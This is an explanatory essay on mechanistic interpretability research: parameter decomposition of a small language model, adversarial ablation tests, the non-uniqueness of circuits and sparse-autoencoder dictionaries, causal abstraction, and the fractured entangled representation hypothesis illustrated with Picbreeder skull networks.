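|---|---|---|
| Remove A and B together | 1 | 0 |
| Keep random fractions of each | 1 + 4(r_A − r_B) | about 1.6, typically |
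| Keep A, remove B | 5 | 4 |

When two components cancel each other, the model needs both, even though removing them together suggests that neither matters. VPD therefore has to count both as important.

Random removal would catch the mistake here, but it does much worse when the error is spread over many pieces. If 500 pieces contribute +0.02 each and another 500 contribute −0.02 each, keeping a random fraction of each piece typically shifts the output by about 0.18, because the changes mostly cancel. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones shifts it by 10.

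The same example shows how the adversarial test can be too strict. In a network with superposition, many mechanisms that are not in use each add a little noise, which normally cancels. An unrestricted optimiser could keep only the noise of one sign, and then almost every piece would count as important. For the final evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same values of r on every text in a batch. It can still find a fault that affects many texts, but it can't fit the noise in a single text.

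Requiring the output to hold under any combination of removals also rules out a lookup table, in which every training text has its own invented piece and no other piece counts as important. If the test removed all the other pieces at once, the table would pass perfectly. But VPD's test can leave some of them switched on, and their effects would ruin the output.

Passing the test would also let researchers build up an account of the whole model from explanations of single inputs, which attribution graphs have not made possible. If one set of pieces explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second, a model with both sets should still handle both texts.

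### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

The model in the paper has 67 million weights and four layers. VPD could split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at any one position.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of pieces. The last column shows how much of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

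| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 pieces therefore describe a weaker model than the original. A rise in loss of 0.23 lowers the probability of the right token by about a fifth on average. Depending on how pieces are removed, the VPD model performs as well as one given 8% to 27% of the original training. The paper compares this range with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Their SAE replaced the activations at only one layer, while VPD replaces nearly every matrix in the model. The result is encouraging, but the models differ so much in size and training that the percentages are hard to compare.

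Results under adversarial removal were poor. After 20 steps, the optimiser found removals that cut the probability of the tokens the original model favoured by a factor of about 2.3 on average (a divergence of 0.83). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score below 11, so these removals left the predictions further from the original model's than uniform guessing would. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason about noise given earlier, but they think much more is achievable and say they don't know how much is enough. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights as the optimiser does, so the result is mainly a warning to people who want to edit the model or combine explanations of different inputs.

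#### Comparison with transcoders

VPD had a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. But transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output, while VPD learns to reproduce the whole model's output. When transcoders also learned to reproduce the whole model's output, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one setting, the loss rose by about 0.23 with transcoders and 0.42 with VPD.

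The transcoders did well only in the conditions they were trained for. During training, some received clean activations from the original model, and others received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. When the clean-trained transcoders were given activations with errors, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders seem to have partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which makes them less mechanistically faithful.

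VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks broad features into narrow ones. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time (by a stricter count than the one that gives 10,000). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

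The team also matched parts between small and large decompositions. In the small transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces. This is weaker evidence than the constant count, because a piece with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's pieces often lack one. When the team repeated VPD with different random starting values, the average similarity between a piece's u direction and its nearest counterpart was 0.48, up from 0.13 before training, on a scale where 1 is identical. For whole pieces it was only 0.28, since the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their u and v directions. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, but those trained to match the whole model's output scored 0.44.

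### Attention without heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a computation can be spread over several heads. VPD's pieces can cover all the heads in a layer. Attention uses one matrix to compute a query at the current position and another to compute a key at each earlier position. If x and y are the activations at those two positions, the score between them is a sum over pairs of pieces:

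score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

A pair of query and key pieces contributes only if the query piece responds to the current position, the key piece responds to the earlier one, and their u directions overlap. Each head uses its own section of the u directions, so the same pair can have different effects in different heads. This description leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the positions.

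In the model's second layer, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. VPD instead found a query piece and a key piece, important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. When the team removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

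A more selective query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key piece for "it" and another mainly for "there" to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". This detection happens mostly in two heads. It is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or 150

The team also traced pieces through the whole model, as other researchers have done with transcoder features. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when they remove everything else, and found six. Four carry the information that the princess is female forward to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

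That circuit fails the adversarial test, even though it looks complete and very readable. When an optimiser chose which of the remaining pieces to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that predict other words. A search that included the adversarial test kept 150 pieces, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443.

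Many researchers find circuits by keeping a small set of parts and removing everything else, and the team thinks most circuits found this way may be unfaithful. A circuit can score highly because the search removed the parts that compete with the answer. An inspector who read only the six-piece circuit would know one way the model arrives at "her", but could not predict what the model does when something else changes.

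### Editing one piece by hand

The team used VPD to change how the model completes emoticons, which are faces typed with punctuation such as a colon and a bracket. They wanted every emoticon to become a surprised face, with the letter "o" for a mouth. Characters like the colon have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on what the model had worked out from the context.

VPD had found six pieces in the third layer that are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon. The team kept the v direction of one piece, so it still responded to the same inputs, and replaced its u direction with the one that makes the model predict "o", scaled by a chosen strength. The edit worked, and a stronger edit made "o" more likely but also disturbed more of the model's other predictions.

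For comparison, the team trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, to make the same change with few side effects. An adapter trained on only 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The comparison may slightly favor the adapters, because the team used the VPD piece to find the training examples.

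Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to it, and that they used the first readable editing method they tried. The experiment shows that someone can work out an edit from a description of the weights and get roughly the expected result. It doesn't show that hand edits are better than ordinary training when examples are available. Hand edits would be more useful where good examples are scarce, or where someone needs to explain what the edit changed.

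### The premise that networks use few mechanisms at a time

VPD relies on a typical network not using all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not using them all equally. Its developers say they take this for granted, and that without it nobody could separate a network into functional units. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

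A small calculation shows why the method needs the assumption. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms, u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ. The same matrix can also be written with two different pieces:

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

Both versions have two rank-one pieces and the same sum, so the weights alone can't distinguish them, but their behaviour on particular inputs can. For an input with v₁ · x = 1 and v₂ · x = 0, the correct output is u₁. In the left version, the first piece supplies all of it and the second does nothing. In the right version, the pieces supply ½(u₁ + u₂) and ½(u₁ − u₂), so both are necessary. VPD selects the left version because it needs fewer pieces on this input. If every input used both mechanisms, both versions would always need two pieces, and VPD would have no basis for selecting the real one.

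A comment under the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that VPD would have trouble separating circuits that are always used together, or many circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position of every prompt. Some mechanisms do run nearly all the time, like the pair that attends to recent tokens. VPD could isolate those two, but they belong to different matrices, and several constantly active mechanisms in one matrix would be harder to tell apart.

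The count of 205 important pieces per position only partly supports the premise, because training rewards VPD for rating few pieces as important, and the model loses accuracy when it runs on those pieces alone. A better test would fix an acceptable loss, such as 2.72, and count how many pieces the model needs to reach it under the adversarial test. If a few hundred were enough, the premise would look sound for this model. If the number rose towards all 10,000 as researchers required more accuracy, only a rough description of the network would be sparse. The premise would also be in doubt if larger models needed a growing share of their pieces on each input.

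A bad result from VPD alone would be inconclusive, because the optimiser might have failed to find the right pieces, or the mechanisms might not be combinations of rank-one matrices. Researchers could check this by building networks of similar size with known mechanisms, some using every mechanism on every input and others using only a few. If VPD recovered the mechanisms of the sparse networks but needed nearly all its pieces on the dense ones, a dense result on a real language model would be evidence against the premise. If it used about 2% of its pieces on both, the low count would reflect the method more than the network.

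### Scale and the gaps between pieces

In the announcement, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) published as an audio narration, the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". So far the evidence comes from a model far smaller than any chatbot, and the paper lists scaling as future work. The network that rates the pieces adds substantial computation. Going by the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. It would have to grow with larger models, and deeper ones may need a longer adversarial search at every training step. The penalties also need careful balancing, because too much pressure to use few pieces ruins the reconstruction and too little leaves too many in use.

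The developers also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. They use rank and frequency as substitutes, but some pieces still do two unrelated jobs. Because a mechanism can involve several matrices, they built a way to group pieces into larger components. This method misses groups whose members act at different positions in the text. They rarely used it, since most pieces were readable on their own.

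Even a perfect list of pieces would leave part of the computation unexplained. Pieces add up within a matrix, but in an MLP the sums then pass through neurons, and each neuron's response depends on its total input. Some neurons output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If one piece contributes −1 to such a neuron and another contributes 2, the neuron's activation is 1. Separately, the pieces would give activations of 0 and 2, which add up to 2. VPD's graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from a graph alone.

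Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should discourage such interactions between unrelated mechanisms, because they would cause errors. In a preliminary check, they estimated how often two pieces strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong interactions were between pieces in the same group or involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. That pattern would make the interactions easier to study, but the measure is crude and doesn't show how much each interaction affects the model's output.

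## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Applying the same method to the same network twice can produce different parts, as VPD's developers found when they repeated their decomposition with new random starting values. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, calling a network's explanation identifiable if exactly one explanation meets a fixed set of standards.

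The search for a single correct decomposition can fail for three reasons. The method may be unstable, so that it returns different answers even if one is best. The standards for judging explanations may be too weak to rule out conflicting ones. Or the network may have no privileged parts, in which case neither a better method nor a stricter standard would produce a single answer.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

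SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. This threshold allows directions up to about 46 degrees apart, which is lenient in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

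Even so, dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, yet its similarity to the entry it was paired with in the other dictionary was only about 0.1. An inspector who trains a single dictionary can therefore miss a feature that another training run would have found.

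The overlap depends heavily on the dictionaries' design and training. Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries agreed less. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss where training can settle. Such minima are a fault in the method and leave open whether a best dictionary exists.

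The parts found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no part splits into smaller ones. For GPT-2 Small, 94% of entries had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. But 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, or 43%, had no close match in a dictionary half as large. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched entries to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they held information that it lacked.

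The larger dictionaries were more complete but less atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 directions, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model saw only the descriptions of an entry's parts, it picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these lists of parts leave a lot out. The team is unsure whether canonical units exist and recommends choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

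### Conflicting explanations that fit every input

An invented network with two neurons shows how weak standards let conflicting explanations through. Its inputs A and B are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR:

n₁ = max(0, A + B)
n₂ = max(0, 2A + 2B − 1)
output = 3n₁ − 2n₂

| Inputs that are 1 | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
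| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose two auditors, Ruth and Omar, study this network. Ruth concludes that n₁ detects "at least one" and n₂ detects "both". Omar concludes the reverse, because he counts n₁ as on only when it reaches 2 and n₂ as on whenever it is above 0. Both say the network outputs 1 for "at least one, but not both", and both accounts fit every input.

Patching can distinguish between the two accounts. The auditors turn one input on and replace n₁'s activation of 1 with 2, its value when both inputs are on. Ruth predicts no change, since at least one input was already on. Omar predicts that the output will fall to 0, since n₁ now signals "both". The network returns 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, Ruth is right, and her account also predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

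Interventions don't always identify a single correct decomposition. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits, and they found 85 that gave the right outputs with everything else removed. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. They also tested two candidate algorithms with swaps like the one above and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activations.

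These counts include explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons. But both algorithms had perfect matches, so the ambiguity wasn't only about location. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest didn't narrow them down to one.

Toy networks may be unusually ambiguous because their tasks are so simple. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, a 2024 paper, reports that different methods of circuit analysis can produce different circuits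 for the same behaviour in a large language model.

A stricter test might rule out many of these alternatives. The 85 XOR circuits were tested with everything outside each circuit removed, and some would probably fail an adversarial test like VPD's, as the six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" did.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general theory of the test that separated Ruth from Omar. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "at least one", and a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In the strict version, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) builds on, each variable has its own block of the network. Researchers usually report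 the share of swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often convert the activations to new coordinates before they make a swap:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(k)))

Here h and k are the activations on two inputs. The map φ converts both to the new coordinates, the swap replaces some of h's coordinates with k's, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. Researchers usually train φ to make the network agree with the algorithm and require it to be a linear map that rotates or reflects the axes. The theory allows any φ that can be reversed.

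Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. With an unrestricted φ, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
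- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activations, φ can act as a lookup table that identifies which inputs went into a swap. It can then supply activations that make the network produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match is perfect, but it gives no information about how the network works, because φ itself is carrying out the algorithm.

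Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. Their task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible φ, the algorithm perfectly matched even language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

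Restricting φ makes the test informative again. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Testing on new cases also helps. When another experiment used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the new names, so it had probably memorised the names it was trained on.

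Neither restriction fully solves the problem. Requiring linear maps assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. This assumption may do little harm, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps made this more likely, and could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

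### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers could try to force a unique answer by accepting only the smallest circuit that passes, but ties would still be possible, and the smallest circuit can be very hard to find. Discarding parts one at a time until no more can be removed may miss it. Suppose a behaviour survives as long as part P is intact, or as long as parts Q and R both are. Ruth discards Q first, then R, and is left with P. Omar discards P first and is left with Q and R. Neither can discard anything more, so both circuits are minimal, but only Ruth's is the smallest.

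An auditor may have to compare a vast number of combinations to be sure of finding the smallest circuit. Forty parts have about a trillion subsets, and VPD found some 10,000 pieces in a small language model. In one version of the problem, the auditor starts with a list of the sets of parts whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. In the example, these sets are P with Q, and P with R. The auditor then looks for the smallest circuit that includes at least one part from each set. This is the minimum hitting set problem. Its yes-or-no version is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though software can often solve particular cases.

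Other versions of the problem may be even harder. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) concerns finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves a circuit's behaviour when all the others are silenced. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and probably harder. Méloux and colleagues cite Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham for the claim that listing every circuit in a complex model is intractable.

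Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, so a trained network could be much easier to analyze than the worst network of its size. The goal of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. In practice, though, most searches use shortcuts, and two auditors who use different shortcuts can end up like Ruth and Omar.

### Networks without privileged directions

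Better methods and stricter standards would not help if the network itself gave no reason to prefer one set of parts. Two matrices applied in a row, with nothing between them, show how this could happen:

W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

R is any rotation. The right-hand version has different intermediate activations but gives the same output for every input. If we ignore the rescaling step, an engineer could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream in this way and adjust the matrices around it without changing any output. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status. Individual neurons do have a special status, because their nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so rotating the numbers first would change the result.

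Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, uses the physics term "gauge freedom" for this kind of choice between internal coordinates and argues that it explains tangled representations. His paper is theoretical, and he leaves experiments to later work.

Some directions remain meaningful however the coordinates are rotated. The direction for Arabic text rotates along with everything else and still matters on Arabic text. The choice of direction is arbitrary only where nothing in the inputs favors one over another. For example, any two perpendicular axes in the plane of the circle that represents the days of the week work equally well.

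Some of the disagreement between dictionaries could come from their picking different directions within the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most entries reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable entries spanned a subspace that was much more consistent across dictionaries than the entries themselves.

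This can happen even in three dimensions. One dictionary might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets consist of perpendicular directions of length one and span the same space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so a researcher who requires a similarity of at least 0.7 to count a feature as shared would report no shared features.

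Gerasimov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features, even though correct directions existed. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the directions within a subspace are arbitrary. The network may lack privileged parts, or the method may have missed them.

The instability may do little practical damage, since removing unstable entries harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable entries. The team also built dictionaries from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. An auditor could do the same, but would lose some rare entries.

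### Whether one answer is necessary

Many sciences work without a single correct description of what they study. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms are based on different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Researchers have also described neural networks without using circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from the 1990s that modelled a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one step at a time, as a machine that moves between a few states.

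This reply works when the descriptions agree about what would happen. A state machine and a circuit can both be right about the same network, as a street map and a bus map can be about the same city. But Ruth and Omar predict different results for the same swap, so their accounts of the XOR network conflict. Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for conflicts by holding fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so different levels of description don't explain their result.

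The pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs only to predict what interventions will do. Supporters of a method that searches for subspaces gave this reply when critics objected that its interventions might activate dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use. A dormant pathway is still useful for controlling the network, but it misleads someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answers.

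#### When two auditors disagree

Reading what a network represents is the use least affected by the lack of a unique decomposition. If Ruth and Omar each build a detector for harmful requests from different dictionary entries, they can still compare the detectors' error rates on new prompts. But if Omar's dictionary has no entry for deception, he can't report that the model doesn't represent it, because training the dictionary with another random seed might have produced one. To explain why the model gave a particular answer, the two auditors' accounts must also agree about what the answer depended on.

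Auditors can still edit a network that has no single correct decomposition, provided that each auditor predicts the results of an edit and tests them. Two different edits may both work. Removing a behaviour is riskier than adding one, because the network may have a second way to produce it. Suppose Ruth traces a behaviour to P, and Omar traces it to Q and R. Both circuits are correct, but the behaviour continues through Q and R if only P is silenced, and through P if only Q and R are. Ruth and Omar need to silence both circuits to remove it.

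Having more than one decomposition is most serious for vouching, because a harmful mechanism may appear in only one of two decompositions that pass the same tests, and a regulator may see only the other. Two complete and faithful accounts would agree about what the network does on every input, even if they divided it up differently. If they disagree about this, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Auditors should therefore look for an input or a swap on which the two accounts' predictions differ, and run it.

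Agreement is weaker evidence, because both auditors may have missed the same mechanism. A claim about the network's method is also harder to certify than one about its outputs. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a developer who may use any map φ can match a network to a reassuring algorithm as easily as to a sinister one, as long as both algorithms give the right outputs on the task. A regulator could limit this by fixing the permitted maps before the audit and choosing test inputs that the developer hasn't seen.

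## The argument that gradient descent leaves tangled internals

A network may be hard to take apart because it is badly organised, though researchers usually blame their method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to leave a network's internals disorganised, even when its outputs are perfect. The paper calls this the fractured entangled representation (FER) hypothesis. It contrasts this with representational optimism, the usually unstated belief that a network's internals improve along with its performance as developers add data and computing power.

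### Fracture and entanglement

A network is fractured if it has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept and uses them in different contexts, such as one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the paper, offers a comparison from biology in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, an interview about the hypothesis. A person's left and right arms grow largely from the same genes, and fracture would be like having a separate set for each arm.

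A network is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. Kumar and colleagues imagine an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the background foliage, perhaps with no way to separate the two effects.

Both faults would make a network harder to govern. In the bank's loan program, fracture would mean calculating the debt limit in two places, so raising it in one would leave it unchanged in the other. Entanglement would mean using a single number for both the debt limit and the minimum age, so changing one would change the other. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

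The FER paper suggests that superposition and polysemantic neurons probably result from fractured and entangled circuitry. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, does not assume this link and says that internals can be hard to interpret without being bad. Internals could also be bad despite being easy to interpret, since two neurons that each have one clear meaning could be redundant copies of the same concept. Cammarata's evidence that most neurons have one main function therefore doesn't refute the FER hypothesis.

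### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main experiment uses small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position, its vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. The picture therefore shows what the network does on every input it can receive, which no picture could do for a language model.

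Each neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can draw its activations as a picture, with red for low values and blue for high ones. They can then see how the network builds the final image, neuron by neuron.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The software then made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated the parents. Networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, and nobody had to aim for a particular result. Over time, users found recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

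Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layout random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at all 65,536 pixels, producing a skull that looks identical to the original.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its neuron pictures are distinct, and the rest are copies that carry values forward. In the trained network, most neurons show lopsided patchworks whose fine detail resembles no part of a skull. The left and right sides match only at the output, after 12 layers.

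The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways meaningless to a viewer. Similarly, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, while a weight that resizes the trained network's apple also alters its stem.

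A simpler picture shows how identical outputs can hide this difference. Suppose the brightness at horizontal position x should be |x|, which is dark in the middle and equally light at both edges. One network uses a single neuron for both sides, and another uses a separate neuron for each:

shared: brightness = w|x|
split: brightness = u · max(0, x) + v · max(0, −x)

With all three weights at 1, the networks draw the same picture. They differ once a weight changes:

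| Network | Change | Brightness at x = −0.6 | Brightness at x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared | w rises to 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Split | u rises to 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose someone then trains both networks on only the right half of a new picture whose brightness is 1.5|x|. The shared network also reproduces the left half correctly, without training on it. The split network's output for the left half doesn't change.

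### From a skull to a language model

The case against representational optimism consists of four claims:

1. Networks with the same outputs can have very different internals.
2. Conventional training tends to produce the tangled kind.
3. The same is true of large models.
4. Tangling makes a network worse at generalising, at creative work and at learning new things without losing old ones.

The skulls establish the first claim about as firmly as an experiment can. Thomas restates it formally as the claim that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes. The other three claims are less well supported.

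One objection is that the trained skull network could be well organised along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Pictures drawn along these directions looked slightly more orderly than pictures of single neurons, but nothing like those from the evolved network. The team also changed groups of weights in random proportions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of directions. The evolved network's picture kept its symmetry under these changes, while the trained network's became distorted.

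The second test is stronger evidence of fracture than of entanglement. If every mechanism in a layer treated the two sides of the skull alike, any mixture of those mechanisms would too, so random changes should have left the trained network's skull symmetrical. But a random change affects several mechanisms at once, so it could alter the eyes and mouth together even in a network with a separate mechanism for each.

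The result doesn't depend on the unusual mix of sine, Gaussian and other functions in the evolved networks' neurons either. Networks built only from neurons that replace negative sums with zero also became disorganised inside. Their neurons showed skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out by the last layer. Kumar and colleagues judged all of this by eye. They chose which single-weight changes to print, trying to show both networks at their best, but they published the complete set. Stanley conceded on The Jim Rutt Show that nobody has a good general measure of FER. He thinks measuring compression alone wouldn't be enough, because a very compact skull network might have no separate control for the mouth.

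### Whether gradient descent is to blame

The two skull networks differ in much more than whether gradient descent set their weights. People guided the evolution of one of them, and people like symmetry. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later generations inherited it. Picbreeder users also judged a network by its mutated offspring. If most of the offspring looked like noise, users had little to build on, so their choices probably favoured networks in which small weight changes alter the picture in meaningful ways. If so, the single-weight test measures a property that selection rewarded in the evolved network but training did not reward in the other.

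*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, which could help show whether human taste is necessary. But the project aimed to reproduce the original's conditions, not the quality of its networks' internals.

The networks also differ in their wiring. An evolved network has few connections, while its layered counterpart has many more weights for gradient descent to adjust. Kumar and colleagues tried to remove this difference by training the original evolved wiring from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck and failed to draw the skull. This leaves no like-for-like comparison of evolution and gradient descent on the same wiring. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, in which a network builds a picture from meaningful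 parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and levels of connectivity. The network's layout may therefore be partly responsible for the tangling.

The training data also favoured the evolved network. A single picture of a skull contains no evidence that a mouth can open while the eyes stay still. Picbreeder's users knew this about faces, and their choices could pass some of that knowledge to the evolved network. A compact network was certain to exist for each target picture, because one had drawn it. Real data come with no such guarantee. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether the network eventually learns that skulls are symmetrical. That would be a much better test of ordinary training, which uses many examples.

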